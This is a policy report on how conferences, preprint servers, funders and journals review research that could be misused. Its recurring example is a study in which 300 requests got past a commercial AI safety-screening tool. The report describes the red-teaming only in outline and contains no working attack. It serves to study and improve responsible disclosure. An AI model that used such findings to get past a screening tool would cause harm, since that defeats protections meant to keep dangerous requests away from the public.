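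The most telling contrast is in the fourth row. Nearly all the teams took precautions against their agent causing damage during the experiment, such as confining it to an isolated network. But half of the teams released their source code or the agent's prompts, so other people could run the agent without those precautions.

Of the 31 papers that acknowledged dual-use risk, 52% offered defenders at least generic recommendations, such as hardening their systems, compared with 9% of the other papers. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Seven papers in the first group (23%) and one in the second (4%) offered concrete measures, but these numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

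The audit may be too harsh on teams that kept their code private. Half of the teams withheld code or prompts, but only 7% gave security as the reason, and the auditors did not credit unexplained withholding. They therefore also calculated a charitable version, which counts all withheld code and all generic advice as countermeasures and treats anyone who protected the laboratory as aware of the danger. On that basis, 96% of papers showed awareness and 70% had a countermeasure, a much smaller gap than in the main count. The auditors could see only what the papers reported, so they may have missed teams that contacted a provider without mentioning it.

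Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit provides a baseline but cannot show whether the rules work. The auditors are sceptical that they do. A team can satisfy most of the requirements by listing stakeholders and harms. If its agent uses known attacks in an isolated laboratory, the team has no new vulnerability to disclose and usually no reason to consult a board, so it can publish the agent with an ethics section that fully meets the rules.

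### Do mandates produce thought or boilerplate?

In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report that USENIX rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle of its 2025 symposium, mainly because they lacked the required ethics section. Many authors had not expected the rule. USENIX then listed the separate ethics section among the main changes in its revised instructions and gave authors an extra page.

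Compliance improved quickly. Over the year, USENIX rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking its submission rules, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If those 245 are the rejections that Hantke and colleagues describe, the rate in the second cycle was below about 9%. Authors had learned to include the section, but the figures don't show how much thought they put into it.

Hantke and colleagues also interviewed 20 security researchers about ethics procedures. More than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX in 2025 than for any other conference. Two junior researchers admitted copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. Some other interviewees warned that strict enforcement would encourage this. The sample is too small to show which reaction is more common.

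Six interviewees said that some work, such as certain cryptographic studies, doesn't need an in-depth discussion of ethics. Those who favour a universal rule reply that the worst problems come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them, and an optional section would miss these people. This argument is persuasive for a short compulsory question, which takes minutes to answer and may help a team notice a danger it had overlooked. It is less persuasive for requiring a full page from everyone, because reviewers who have read 20 empty statements may skim the next one, which could belong to a high-risk failure report.

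A mandate can also make authors reflect without reducing the danger. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that ethical discussion often falls short because authors are unaware of the implications of their work. That could explain why some teams left ethics out altogether, but not why 24 of the 31 papers in the audit whose authors acknowledged dual-use risk had no concrete measure against it. Those authors needed a rule requiring them to report what they had done about the risk.

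### Asking for containment

Conferences now mostly ask who could be harmed. The auditors propose a different central question: "what concrete steps prevent it, and what residual harm is accepted?" They would also require advice for defenders, a report to the provider whenever a team bypasses a model's safeguards, and an assessment of how better models could change the danger.

A conference could build a short form for failure reports on these ideas. It could begin with one question for everyone, on whether the paper, code or data would help a reader defeat a safeguard or break into a system. Authors who could truthfully answer "no" would stop there, which would spare the cryptographers. The rest would answer six more:

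1. Which files or passages would a reader need in order to repeat the failure, and are any of them already public?
2. Which of these have you removed or restricted, and who can still get them?
3. Whom have you told, when did you tell them, and what have they changed?
4. What can people who depend on the system do to protect themselves now?
5. What harm could still follow, and why should the paper appear anyway?
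6. What development, such as a more capable model, would change your answers?

Such questions are useful because a reviewer can check many of the answers. If the screening-tool team writes that it believes the benefits of publication outweigh the risks, that sentence would pass in many ethics statements, but it answers none of the first four questions. If the team instead writes that it sent the company all 300 requests on 3 March and removed them from the public code, a reviewer with no training in ethics can check the code for them. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees wanted a similar format, and several suggested a template like the NeurIPS checklist with room for open answers.

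Checkable questions can also encourage authors to withhold code, because that is the easiest way to have something to report under the second question, whether or not it makes anyone safer. In the audit, papers that released code or prompts acknowledged dual-use risk more often than those that withheld them (70% against 44%), and were also more likely to offer a countermeasure if generic advice is counted. Conferences should therefore accept "nothing, because the method is already widely available" as a full answer if the authors support it with evidence, so that the form doesn't favour secretive teams over open ones.

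The first answer is sensitive because attackers could use it to find the dangerous material. NeurIPS prints the checklist in the final paper, and a conference that did the same would make that answer public. It could instead keep the first answer confidential and publish the others. Readers would then know what the authors had held back and why, and could challenge the decision.

No conference has tested a form like this on failure reports. A fair trial would give half the relevant teams the new questions and the other half an ordinary ethics statement, then compare what each group had released a few months after publication. Counting the measures authors described on the form would not be enough, because a team can promise to restrict its code and later post all of it.

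## How reviewers flag a paper and what ethics reviewers do with it

Authors' statements about the dangers of their work matter only if someone at the conference reads them critically. Ordinary reviewers do this first, and most of them know more about machine learning than about misuse. They can flag a paper for ethics review, but papers that nobody flags usually don't get one.

### A flagged paper at NeurIPS in 2026

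Suppose the screening-tool team submits its study to NeurIPS and puts the 300 successful requests in the supplementary file. The NeurIPS (2026) timetable gave reviewers from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews. On the form, they had to tick either a box for no or very minor ethical concerns or a box for a major one. They were to request an ethics review only if the concern would justify rejection once confirmed. NeurIPS also asked them not to lower their score when they requested one, so that a paper wouldn't lose marks over an unchecked suspicion. Area chairs could also flag papers.

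Reviewers who were already certain of a problem instead ticked "clear major concern", described the problem in the main part of the review and left it to the area chair, with no ethics reviewer involved. One of NeurIPS's examples is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The reviewer can ask the authors to add the discussion, or favour rejection and encourage them to try another conference. This saves time on ordinary omissions but works poorly for a high-risk failure report. A team that ignores the danger may never hear from an expert on it, and a paper sent to another conference still contains the operational detail.

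The other flagged papers went to ethics reviewers, volunteers who took up to five each. Their main review period ran from 6 to 20 July, and NeurIPS kept some reviewers in reserve until 13 August for late requests. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), ethics reviewers must confirm or refute each flag. They also look for dangers that the flag missed, judge whether the authors have done enough about the risks and suggest further measures. Authors don't have to remove the risk completely. For the screening-tool study, an ethics reviewer might ask whether the company has received the 300 requests, and recommend keeping them out of the public code.

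The authors could read this advice and respond to it, but could not see the ethics reviewer's name. The reviewers and area chair then finished the discussion among themselves. Ethics reviewers have no vote but can affect the result, because NeurIPS reserves its two highest scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. In past cases, NeurIPS gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

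### Flags and disagreements in 2021

NeurIPS tried out ethics review in 2020 and first ran it at full scale in 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, about 3%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors make specific changes, and all eight teams did. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

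Flagged papers had an acceptance rate of 16%, compared with 25.6% overall. Only one paper was rejected on ethical grounds, which can't explain the gap. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for instance for presenting results badly.

Reviewers rarely agreed on what to flag. Only eight papers received a flag from more than one reviewer. NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two independent committees as part of an experiment on consistency. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced less than one match on average, so the overlap reflected more than chance. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other.

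The ethics reviewers disagreed as well. Of the papers that two of them examined, both saw an ethical issue in about 39%, neither did in about 35%, and only one did in the remaining 26%. Bengio and colleagues concluded that NeurIPS needed better guidance on what counts as an ethical issue.

The organisers' list of common problems includes attacks on publicly deployed systems that authors had not properly disclosed to those responsible before publication. Ethics reviewers usually recommended adding a discussion of the problem, but sometimes asked for limits on who could get the code or data. Authors responded to 31% of the ethics reviews. The organisers intended the process to be educational rather than prohibitive, which is a real limitation when a paper is dangerous, because authors can learn from good advice and still publish the dangerous detail.

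### Research ethics committees at security conferences

Three of the four leading computer security conferences have a standing research ethics committee. The first two set theirs up in 2022, after a controversy over a paper known as "Hypocrite Commits", which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted for its 2021 meeting. University of Minnesota researchers had deliberately submitted code changes containing vulnerabilities to the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system without prior consent. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers, and nine mentioned the paper when explaining why conferences had become more sensitive to ethics, although one senior researcher called it only a catalyst.

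In that case, unlike in the screening-tool study, the harm came from the experiment, which used the kernel's maintainers as subjects without asking them.

The first committee at USENIX Security consisted of 15 experienced programme committee members from different research fields. Typically, one or two members read a flagged paper and question its authors through the submission website. They might ask the screening-tool team who already has the requests, what the company has fixed and why readers need the full set. The main advantage over a single written opinion is that members can ask another question when an answer is unclear.

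The committee then makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. Most of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees thought the right to reject unethical work was essential, but only as a last resort after the authors have had a chance to respond. Authors can still fix some problems at that stage, such as not having told a vendor about a flaw, but nobody can undo the mistreatment of participants. An advisory committee suits this approach because its job is to clarify the facts, and it leaves the decision to people who can weigh the danger against the rest of the paper.

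Chairs have sometimes published a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page. Some interviewees valued the transparency, but others worried about setting a precedent and pointed out that preprints usually lack the statement. For a high-risk failure report, this compromise would increase the risk, because the statement would draw attention to the paper without removing the operational detail.

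The fourth conference, CCS, has no central ethics committee. The chairs of its subject tracks handle ethical concerns in their own fields. This leaves decisions to people who know the field, but makes it harder to keep them consistent across tracks.

### ACL Rolling Review and the problem of false flags

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs ACL Rolling Review, a shared service that reviews papers for several conferences on language technology. Reviewers' flags go first to ethics chairs, who decide which papers need a full ethics review. Under ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, the chairs read the reviewer's justification and, if in doubt, the abstract or more of the paper. They dismiss flags without substance, sometimes with a note to the reviewer and authors, and assign one ethics reviewer to each remaining paper. ACL suggests choosing someone from another country,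 because governments and institutions can put pressure on ethics reviewers.

About 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 3.77% of that year's submissions, so sorting flags first doesn't necessarily lead to fewer ethics reviews. It does spare volunteers the empty ones. According to Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, a "huge majority" of flags came with a justification that was blank or said something like "None". Other common mistakes were:

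- **Flagging a missing section.** The action editor, who oversees the paper's review, can deal with an absent ethics section or an incomplete checklist.
- **Flagging a problem the reviewer has already identified.** If the issue is copyright, consent or transparency, the reviewer can usually just ask the authors to fix it.
- **Flagging a whole subject.** Some reviewers assumed that every paper needed an ethics review if it used data, human annotators or sensitive material, concerned a field such as medicine, or was itself about ethics.

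*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers but gave no category of concern for 115 of them. The form had no space for reviewers to explain their concerns, so the organisers had to check all 115 by hand and found no apparent issue in 103.

False flags are a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because few people are available to spot dangerous papers. The machine-learning conference ICML had 56 ethics reviewers for 24,661 submissions in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. If its reviewers had flagged papers at the 2023 NeurIPS rate, each ethics reviewer would have had about 17 papers to read, even with only one ethics reviewer per paper.

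Warnings against false flags can also lead reviewers to flag too little. Alikhani and Prabhakaran say that a dataset on a sensitive subject, such as misinformation, doesn't need a full review just because of its possible dual use. That is reasonable, but their examples of datasets that may need a full review involve marginalised communities and annotators who read traumatic material. A reviewer who followed those examples might not flag a high-risk failure report.

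### Where a dangerous finding fits on the form

The options on a flagging form influence what reviewers notice and which expert sees the paper. ICML (2026) offered seven areas of expertise and asked reviewers to explain their concern in detail. ICML's *Research Ethics* gives examples of what most of these areas cover. The table compares them with the eight major concerns on the NeurIPS form, using the screening-tool study as a test case.

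| Subject | NeurIPS | ICML | Does the study fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research practice | Improper research involving human subjects | Responsible research practice | No, the team tested software |
| Data | Data privacy, copyright and consent; data quality and representativeness | Privacy and security | Only in name, since ICML's example concerns personal information |
| Fairness | Discrimination, bias and unfairness | Discrimination, bias and fairness | No |
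| Harmful uses | Safety and security; deception and harassment; human rights | Inappropriate potential applications and impact | Yes at NeurIPS, under "safety and security"; loosely at ICML, whose example is weapons |
| Environment | Environmental impact | No separate option | No |
| Law | Partly under data | Legal compliance | Perhaps, if the tests broke the tool's terms of use |
| Integrity | No separate option | Research integrity | No, the results are true |
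| Anything else | "Clear major concern", which goes to the area chair | Other | Yes, if the reviewer explains why |

At ICML, a reviewer worried about the 300 requests might choose "privacy and security" because of its name and get an expert on personal data. "Inappropriate applications" isn't quite right either, because the tool is meant to block misuse and the danger comes from describing its gap. "Other" is accurate but doesn't help the organisers find the right person.

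NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) includes the example of a new attack that gives malicious people an advantage, for which authors would be expected to offer defences. This is useful when a defence exists, but it gives reviewers no guidance on a flaw that nobody can yet fix.

FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, includes "dangerous materials and practices" in its list of possible concerns. At FAccT (2026), the programme chairs first confirm the concern and may then add reviewers from the relevant field. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has no categories on its 2026 form. ICLR (2025) asks reviewers only whether the paper may violate its code of ethics and, if so, why. This avoids putting a concern in the wrong category, but it relies on reviewers to think of misuse unprompted.

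### How review can spread the danger

Peer review gives people access to a paper they might otherwise never have seen. At a large conference, three to five reviewers and several chairs can read it before anyone flags it. Ethics review adds only a few more readers, but they are the ones most likely to study the dangerous part. NeurIPS recruits ethics reviewers through an open self-nomination form, and its 2026 call does not mention security vetting.

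Conferences rely on confidentiality rules to contain this risk. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share a submission with anyone outside the process, use its code for other purposes or enter it into an AI system that the conference hasn't approved. But in the ICML survey, 22.5% of respondents whose policy banned AI tools admitted to using one. Anyone who pasted a high-risk failure report into a commercial chatbot would have given a copy to the company that runs it.

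The software can also fail. In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, the website several of these conferences use to manage reviews, led to a leak. ICLR (2025) learned that a dataset with details of 10,000 of its submissions was circulating, and had all known public copies taken down within days. Meanwhile, a malicious commenter posted reviewers' identities on 600 papers.

A flag can cause a different kind of harm by showing readers where to find dangerous material. This is a particular problem at ICLR, which publishes its reviews while papers are still under consideration. For its 2027 conference, ICLR (2026) scheduled the release of reviews for 29 October 2026, almost six weeks before the decisions. Authors may withdraw a paper after the submission deadline but can't delete it, and any code in the supplementary file becomes public. A reviewer who wrote that one appendix contained a working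 attack would direct every reader to it. Nishi and colleagues found 1,100 flagged papers from the 2026 conference by searching the public reviews for the flag, and an attacker could do the same.

ICLR offers authors some protection. They can share code in a comment that only the reviewers and area chairs can see, and they can report possible ethics violations to the area chair in a private message. Neither option helps a team that has already put dangerous material in the paper itself.

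NeurIPS is more careful. It doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and it publishes an ethics review only if the paper is accepted and its authors agree. But it publishes the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper and the discussion with the authors. Reviewers who choose the "clear major concern" option must describe the concern in a part of the review that may later become public, which could draw attention to the risk. A rebuttal can be just as revealing. If the screening-tool team wrote that it had removed the requests from an appendix, a reader would know to look for an older preprint.

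Luccioni and colleagues saw an educational benefit in public ethics reviews, although they feared unhelpful public involvement. If the reviews stay entirely private, outsiders can't tell whether ethics reviewers are fair or consistent. A conference could keep the details confidential and still publish how many papers reviewers flagged for possible misuse, what the ethics reviewers recommended and how often the chairs followed their advice.

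### A better flag for dangerous findings

The easiest improvement would be a separate misuse category for high-risk failure reports. Reviewers would have to name the kind of harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a weapon. Some evidence suggests that the form affects what they report. In 2023, when NeurIPS began requiring main-track reviewers to choose at least one area, fairness flags rose from 47 to 122, and privacy and security flags rose from 63 to 91. Some of that increase may be due to differences in the papers rather than the new rule.

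A misuse category would also lead to mistaken flags, because some reviewers would tick it for every paper about an attack. The guidance should include examples of what not to flag, such as a study that repeats a published attack on an obsolete model, or a paper that reports a failure rate without the means to reproduce it. If chairs checked each flag first, as they do at ACL Rolling Review, they would catch many of the remaining mistakes.

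Reviewers also need a confidential way to describe the danger. OpenReview already allows comments that only certain people can read, so a conference would mainly have to change its instructions. The reviewer would identify the dangerous passage in a note to the chairs and leave it out of the review, which might become public. The chairs could then restrict access to the supplementary file before involving anyone else. They should show the note to the authors so that they can correct any misunderstanding.

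Finding ethics reviewers who understand the particular danger is the hardest improvement to make. An expert in biased hiring software may not know whether a set of chemistry questions is dangerous. At NeurIPS in 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in fairness, and reviewers had flagged 34 papers for that concern. Only 34 ethics reviewers had expertise in privacy and security, which was the concern for 51 papers. The organisers did not count expertise in weapons or biology.

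A conference could keep a short list of vetted specialists and consult them only after the chairs had confirmed a misuse flag. A specialist would need only the relevant passage, and the chairs could ask what it would let a reader do that published sources do not. This question is narrower than whether the paper is ethical, and two specialists are more likely to agree on the answer.

Specialists often have a stake in the result, though. Many of the people who best understand a commercial screening tool work for its maker or for a competitor, and NeurIPS's conflict-of-interest rules cover only recent employment and personal ties. The maker's engineers could tell the chairs whether the 300 requests still work, but someone with no stake in the product should advise on whether to publish them.

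## When review comes too late: preprints, resubmissions and earlier checks

By the time a conference reviews a paper, the authors have finished their experiments and may already have put the paper online. If the programme chairs decide that the screening-tool study is too dangerous to publish, they can reject it, but they can't recall a preprint that contains the 300 successful requests. A conference can withhold the endorsement that authors want, but it has little control over whether attackers get the information.

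Two of the security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed weren't worried that a rejected paper might appear elsewhere, because such papers have "basically no impact" and count for little in an academic career. That may be enough to discourage researchers from mistreating participants, but a criminal looking for a way past the screening tool can use the paper wherever it is published. Authors may not lose prestige either, since one interviewee had seen one of the four leading security conferences accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds.

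### Preprints and the limits of moderation

arXiv, a free public server, is the main site for computer science preprints. Its volunteer moderators, who hold the highest degree in their field, check each paper before it goes public, but they don't review it as a conference would and can't give the authors feedback. The moderation rules list reasons for declining a paper, including poor scholarship, plagiarism, a lack of original research and grossly offensive images, but not hazardous content or dual-use risk. arXiv reserves the right to decline anything, so a moderator could turn away a high-risk failure report, but the rules contain no instruction to look for one and no guidance on how to judge it.

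Once a paper is public, arXiv treats it as part of the permanent scholarly record. It considers a removal request only if the submitter had no legal right to post the paper. It may also withdraw a paper that breaks its policies, but its published rules don't specifically cover a working method for defeating a safeguard. A team that posted the 300 requests and regretted it the next day would have no reliable way to get them removed.

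Recent enforcement has focused on the quality of papers. CERN Courier (July 2026) reported that authors risk a year's suspension from arXiv if they submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist. This rule wouldn't stop a carefully written paper that contains a working attack.

Many teams post preprints to claim credit for a result or get comments, not to avoid review. Conferences could at least ask authors whether a public version exists and whether it contains operational detail. The answer would come too late to prevent the release, but ethics reviewers could use it to judge whether removing an appendix would still help. If the requests were already online, reviewers could focus on making sure the tool's owner knew about them.

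### What authors change after a flag

Authors often submit a rejected paper to another conference, where its ethics flag doesn't carry over. Nishi and colleagues examined what authors do about a flag once the original reviewers no longer have power over the paper. They chose ICLR because it makes all its submissions and reviews public, even for rejected papers. They found 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of the submissions from 2022 onward (the 2021 data don't show flags), and 1,857 of the flagged papers were rejected or withdrawn.

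The team then searched an open index of scholarly works for later versions of these papers. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of authors, so a search by title alone would have missed many. The team narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601 likely matches, then read each pair and confirmed that 446 were the same project. For each of these, they compared the parts of the two versions that related to the flagged concern.

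| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms or limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or experiments | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, authors made no relevant changes or changed mainly the wording. In the other 17%, they made changes such as adding safety evaluations, removing details that identified people or limiting access to data. The screening-tool team could make its paper safer without redoing its experiment, by taking the requests out of the public files. That would count as a procedural change, and only 71 of the 446 papers (16%) had any procedural change.

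Authors were more accommodating while reviewers could still change their scores. Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes. The research appeared to have changed in 11 cases and not in eight. In the other six, the relevant practice was already in place before the flag. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, but these were missing from the later version of the paper. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so authors had little reason to prioritize it.

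The team also invited 25 authors to interviews, and three accepted. One described later versions as "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics, and thought peer review mainly filtered out papers. Another had cut a contested part and recruited 5,000 people for a further round of data labelling, but felt the main criticism was about presentation. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". Three volunteers can't represent authors in general, but their accounts fit the pattern in the papers.

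The 83% figure may not apply to high-risk failure reports, because the flags covered all kinds of ethics concerns, including fairness and consent, and Nishi and colleagues give no separate result for misuse. They also traced only 24% of the flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, the strongest effect a flag could have, and the researchers would have missed those cases. Conversely, some of the 76 papers with substantive changes may have changed for unrelated reasons.

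Leaving a paper unchanged can also be the right response, because many flags are mistaken, as the NeurIPS organisers found in 2022. The study by Nishi and colleagues is good evidence that authors seldom make visible changes to their research after a flag and a rejection. However, it doesn't report how many of the ICLR flags were justified, so it can't show how many authors should have made changes.

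### Carrying a flag to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that authors should confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags. These authors would state the category of each concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. The conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look at the concern. Its ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier review or learn which conference it came from.

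The proposal addresses a serious gap. If conferences disagree about flags as often as the two NeurIPS committees did in 2021, a dangerous paper flagged at one conference would usually go unflagged at the next. Disclosure would make a second look depend much less on luck.

Authors would have to declare mistaken flags too. If a reviewer flagged an innocuous dataset, the team might have to explain itself at every conference until one accepted the paper, and an ethics reviewer who knew about the flag might look harder for a problem. Ethics reviewers could also have considerable extra work. Of the flagged ICLR papers, 74% ended in rejection or withdrawal. At that rate, about 820 of the 1,100 papers flagged in 2026 would be rejected or withdrawn. If they were all resubmitted to ICML, each of its 56 ethics reviewers would get about 15 extra papers. The real number would be lower, because authors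 would spread their papers across conferences and give up on some.

Conferences could reduce both problems by requiring authors to declare only flags that a chair or ethics reviewer had confirmed. A later ethics reviewer could cancel a flag if the authors had fixed the problem or shown that the concern was wrong. For a high-risk failure report, this second check could be quick: the reviewer would ask whether the owner of the flawed system had received the details and whether the submitted files still contained them.

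The rule would be hard to enforce, since NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. Unless the conferences shared records, a chair could look up an old flag from ICLR but not one from NeurIPS. Hantke and colleagues asked their interviewees about a closer form of cooperation, a single ethics committee for the four leading security conferences. The interviewees gave the idea an average score of 4 out of 5, but even supporters doubted that one committee could serve conferences with separate management and tight schedules. Some preferred a joint body that would set general principles and leave individual cases to each conference. A confidential register of confirmed flags could fit that arrangement, but it would not affect a team that left its preprint online and never resubmitted it.

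### Review at the funding stage

Nishi and colleagues also recommend a compulsory ethics submission early in a project, while researchers can still change how they collect data and design experiments. Stanford University set up a similar early check, the Ethics and Society Review, in 2020. Researchers who apply for AI grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The institute first selects proposals on merit. At least two academics from different fields then comment on each one and can ask the researchers to respond. The institute doesn't release the money until the review is complete.

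*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the review's first year, which covered 41 proposals. The panel asked researchers on all six large projects and 10 of the 35 smaller ones to respond, and eventually supported every project. Among the smaller projects, researchers mentioned dual-use risk in 10 of their statements. Panellists raised it for another eight projects where the researchers had not.

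Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses they said that the process had influenced the project's design. In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change, including one who had changed how the project dealt with dual-use risk. Another said the panel's concerns were about data that the team had already collected, so even review at the funding stage can come too late. The evaluation had no comparison group and relied on self-reports, and a few of the researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics process.

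A panel can recognise a risk without requiring researchers to address it. In one project, researchers planned AI models that would analyse satellite and similar images for environmental purposes, and acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use the models for surveillance. They argued that such governments could already build their own, and promised to work only on sustainability. Panellists pointed out that naming a possible misuse does nothing to stop it and suggested further measures, but let the project go ahead without requiring a reply.

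By November 2024, the process had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of projects. Researchers on one project planned software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. An example in the application form made them realise that someone could use the software to develop poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but panellists asked for more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers decided that existing guidance was inadequate and came back to the review programme for help. In response, the programme developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

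That case is a good argument for early review, because the team learned of the danger from the form while it was still planning the software. But Stanford HAI gives no figures on how many teams kept their promises or published less operational detail as a result.

The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme reviewed the ethics of every proposal in line for funding. As *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains, applicants first completed a checklist. Staff sorted some of the proposals, at least two outside experts screened those that needed it, and the most serious or complex cases could receive a fuller assessment. Similar sorting would also help universities. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that an initial check by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals that Stanford's academics have to read.

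A funder can review only the projects that need its money. Bernstein and colleagues respond to the concern that their process threatens academic freedom by noting that researchers can seek funding elsewhere, but so can a team with a risky project. Some failure reports also cost very little to produce. For example, two graduate students could send a few thousand requests to a public screening tool without applying for a grant.

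### Pre-registration and federated boards

A check on the research plan could cover projects however they were funded. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences often pre-register a study, filing their plan before they collect data. Hantke and colleagues note that some security researchers have suggested adapting this practice so that ethical evaluation comes before the experiment. For studies that scan live websites, for example, an independent body would review the research question, the expected results and the reasons a safer design wouldn't work.

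Pre-registered plans are often public, which would be a problem for some failure reports. A plan to test one type of request against a named screening tool could show attackers where to look. The reviewing body would have to keep such plans confidential, at least until the tool's owner had fixed the flaw.

University ethics boards already review research plans in advance, but dual-use risk is largely outside their remit. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* notes that these boards may decline to consider the disclosure of vulnerabilities. One researcher interviewed for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) said that most boards they knew lacked the knowledge to check internet measurement studies. Another advised contacting the board "very early" because approval could take a long time.

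TU Braunschweig's *Responsible research* (2025) describes a proposal to pool the expertise of boards at different institutions. The security researcher Alexandra Dirksen and her colleagues call the plan Federated Ethics Boards. Researchers would submit a project to a central office, which would assign it to a panel at random while taking account of expertise. The panel would help improve the design and then issue a certificate that the researchers could show to conferences and funders. A public database would record some of the decisions.

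The network would help researchers whose own university has no suitable board, and random assignment would make it harder to seek out a lenient board. But it is still a proposal, and no results yet show that it prevents harm. CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, says it is looking for other ethics boards to connect with and hopes to build a larger network.

Early advice may also attract few users unless it is compulsory. Two of Hantke and colleagues' senior interviewees recalled a service that answered researchers' questions about the ethics of their papers. It closed because interest was low and the researchers who most needed advice might not have thought deeply about ethics. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult ethics committees earlier, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the capacity.

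Conferences could create demand by requiring a certificate, but this would delay harmless studies along with dangerous ones. A delay can also reduce safety when a team suspects a serious flaw in a system people are already using. A short form that quickly cleared low-risk projects would limit the delay, as long as somebody checked a sample of the answers.

### Failures nobody expected

Early review works best when a team sets out to find failures. If the team plans to look for gaps in the screening tool, a panel can decide in advance who should receive any requests that get past it. But a team might plan only to measure how often the tool wrongly blocks harmless medical questions, then notice by accident that it lets through a certain kind of dangerous request. A panel reviewing the original plan would have had no reason for concern.

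*Operationalizing Cybersecurity Research Ethics Review* (2023) comes closest to dealing with this situation. It combines questions for assessing a planned study with a procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities that researchers discover along the way, and it outlines a policy universities could adopt to make the procedure part of their rules. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019), Dawson, Lignou and colleagues make a related case for examining research after it has taken place, because advance approval can become a box-ticking exercise. The table shows what would bring the accidental finding to someone's attention under each approach.

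| Check | What would prompt a second look | Would it come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's funding review | An annual update, which Bernstein and colleagues planned to add to grant reports | Only if the update were due before the team posted a preprint |
| Pre-registration | A duty to report changes to the plan | Only if the duty covered unexpected results as well as new methods |
| Federated boards | A further application from the team | Only if the team chose to apply again or the certificate required it |
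| Procedure for discoveries | The discovery itself | Yes, if the team recognised the danger |
| Retrospective review | The end of the study | Only if it took place before publication |

Funders and ethics boards could make it a condition of every approval that a team whose results include a way to defeat a safeguard must consult a named person before posting anything. Other projects would have almost no extra work. The condition would depend on researchers noticing that a result was dangerous, so a supervisor should ask about this before each preprint goes online. The named person would have to reply within days, because a team that feared losing credit to a competitor might not wait much longer.

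## Screening every manuscript: biology journals and automated tools

An ethics flag works only if a reviewer notices the danger, and early checks depend heavily on authors noticing it. Some biology journals reduce this dependence by screening every manuscript for dual-use risk. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes 16 journals, has done so since at least 2015. In *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023), it offered its process as a model for other publishers.

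### Three phases at the American Society for Microbiology

Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues (2015), in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, divide dual-use review into screening, discussion and decision. During screening, authors declare possible dual-use concerns in their cover letters, and software searches manuscripts for worrying phrases and the names of germs and toxins on a US government list of especially dangerous agents. The journals also ask reviewers about dual use on every paper.

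If any of these checks raises a concern, the editor in chief looks at the paper and can refer it to a committee of five. According to *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023), the committee includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In the last phase, the journal can publish the paper, publish it with an editorial about the risk, redact it or reject it.

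The first phase has to take little effort per manuscript because the journals handle so many. In *Women Are Underrepresented and Receive Differential Outcomes at ASM Journals*, Hagan, Topçuoğlu and colleagues (2020) used more than 100,000 ASM manuscript records from January 2012 to August 2018, though some may be revisions of the same paper. Gordon and colleagues found that by 2023 ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with editorials.

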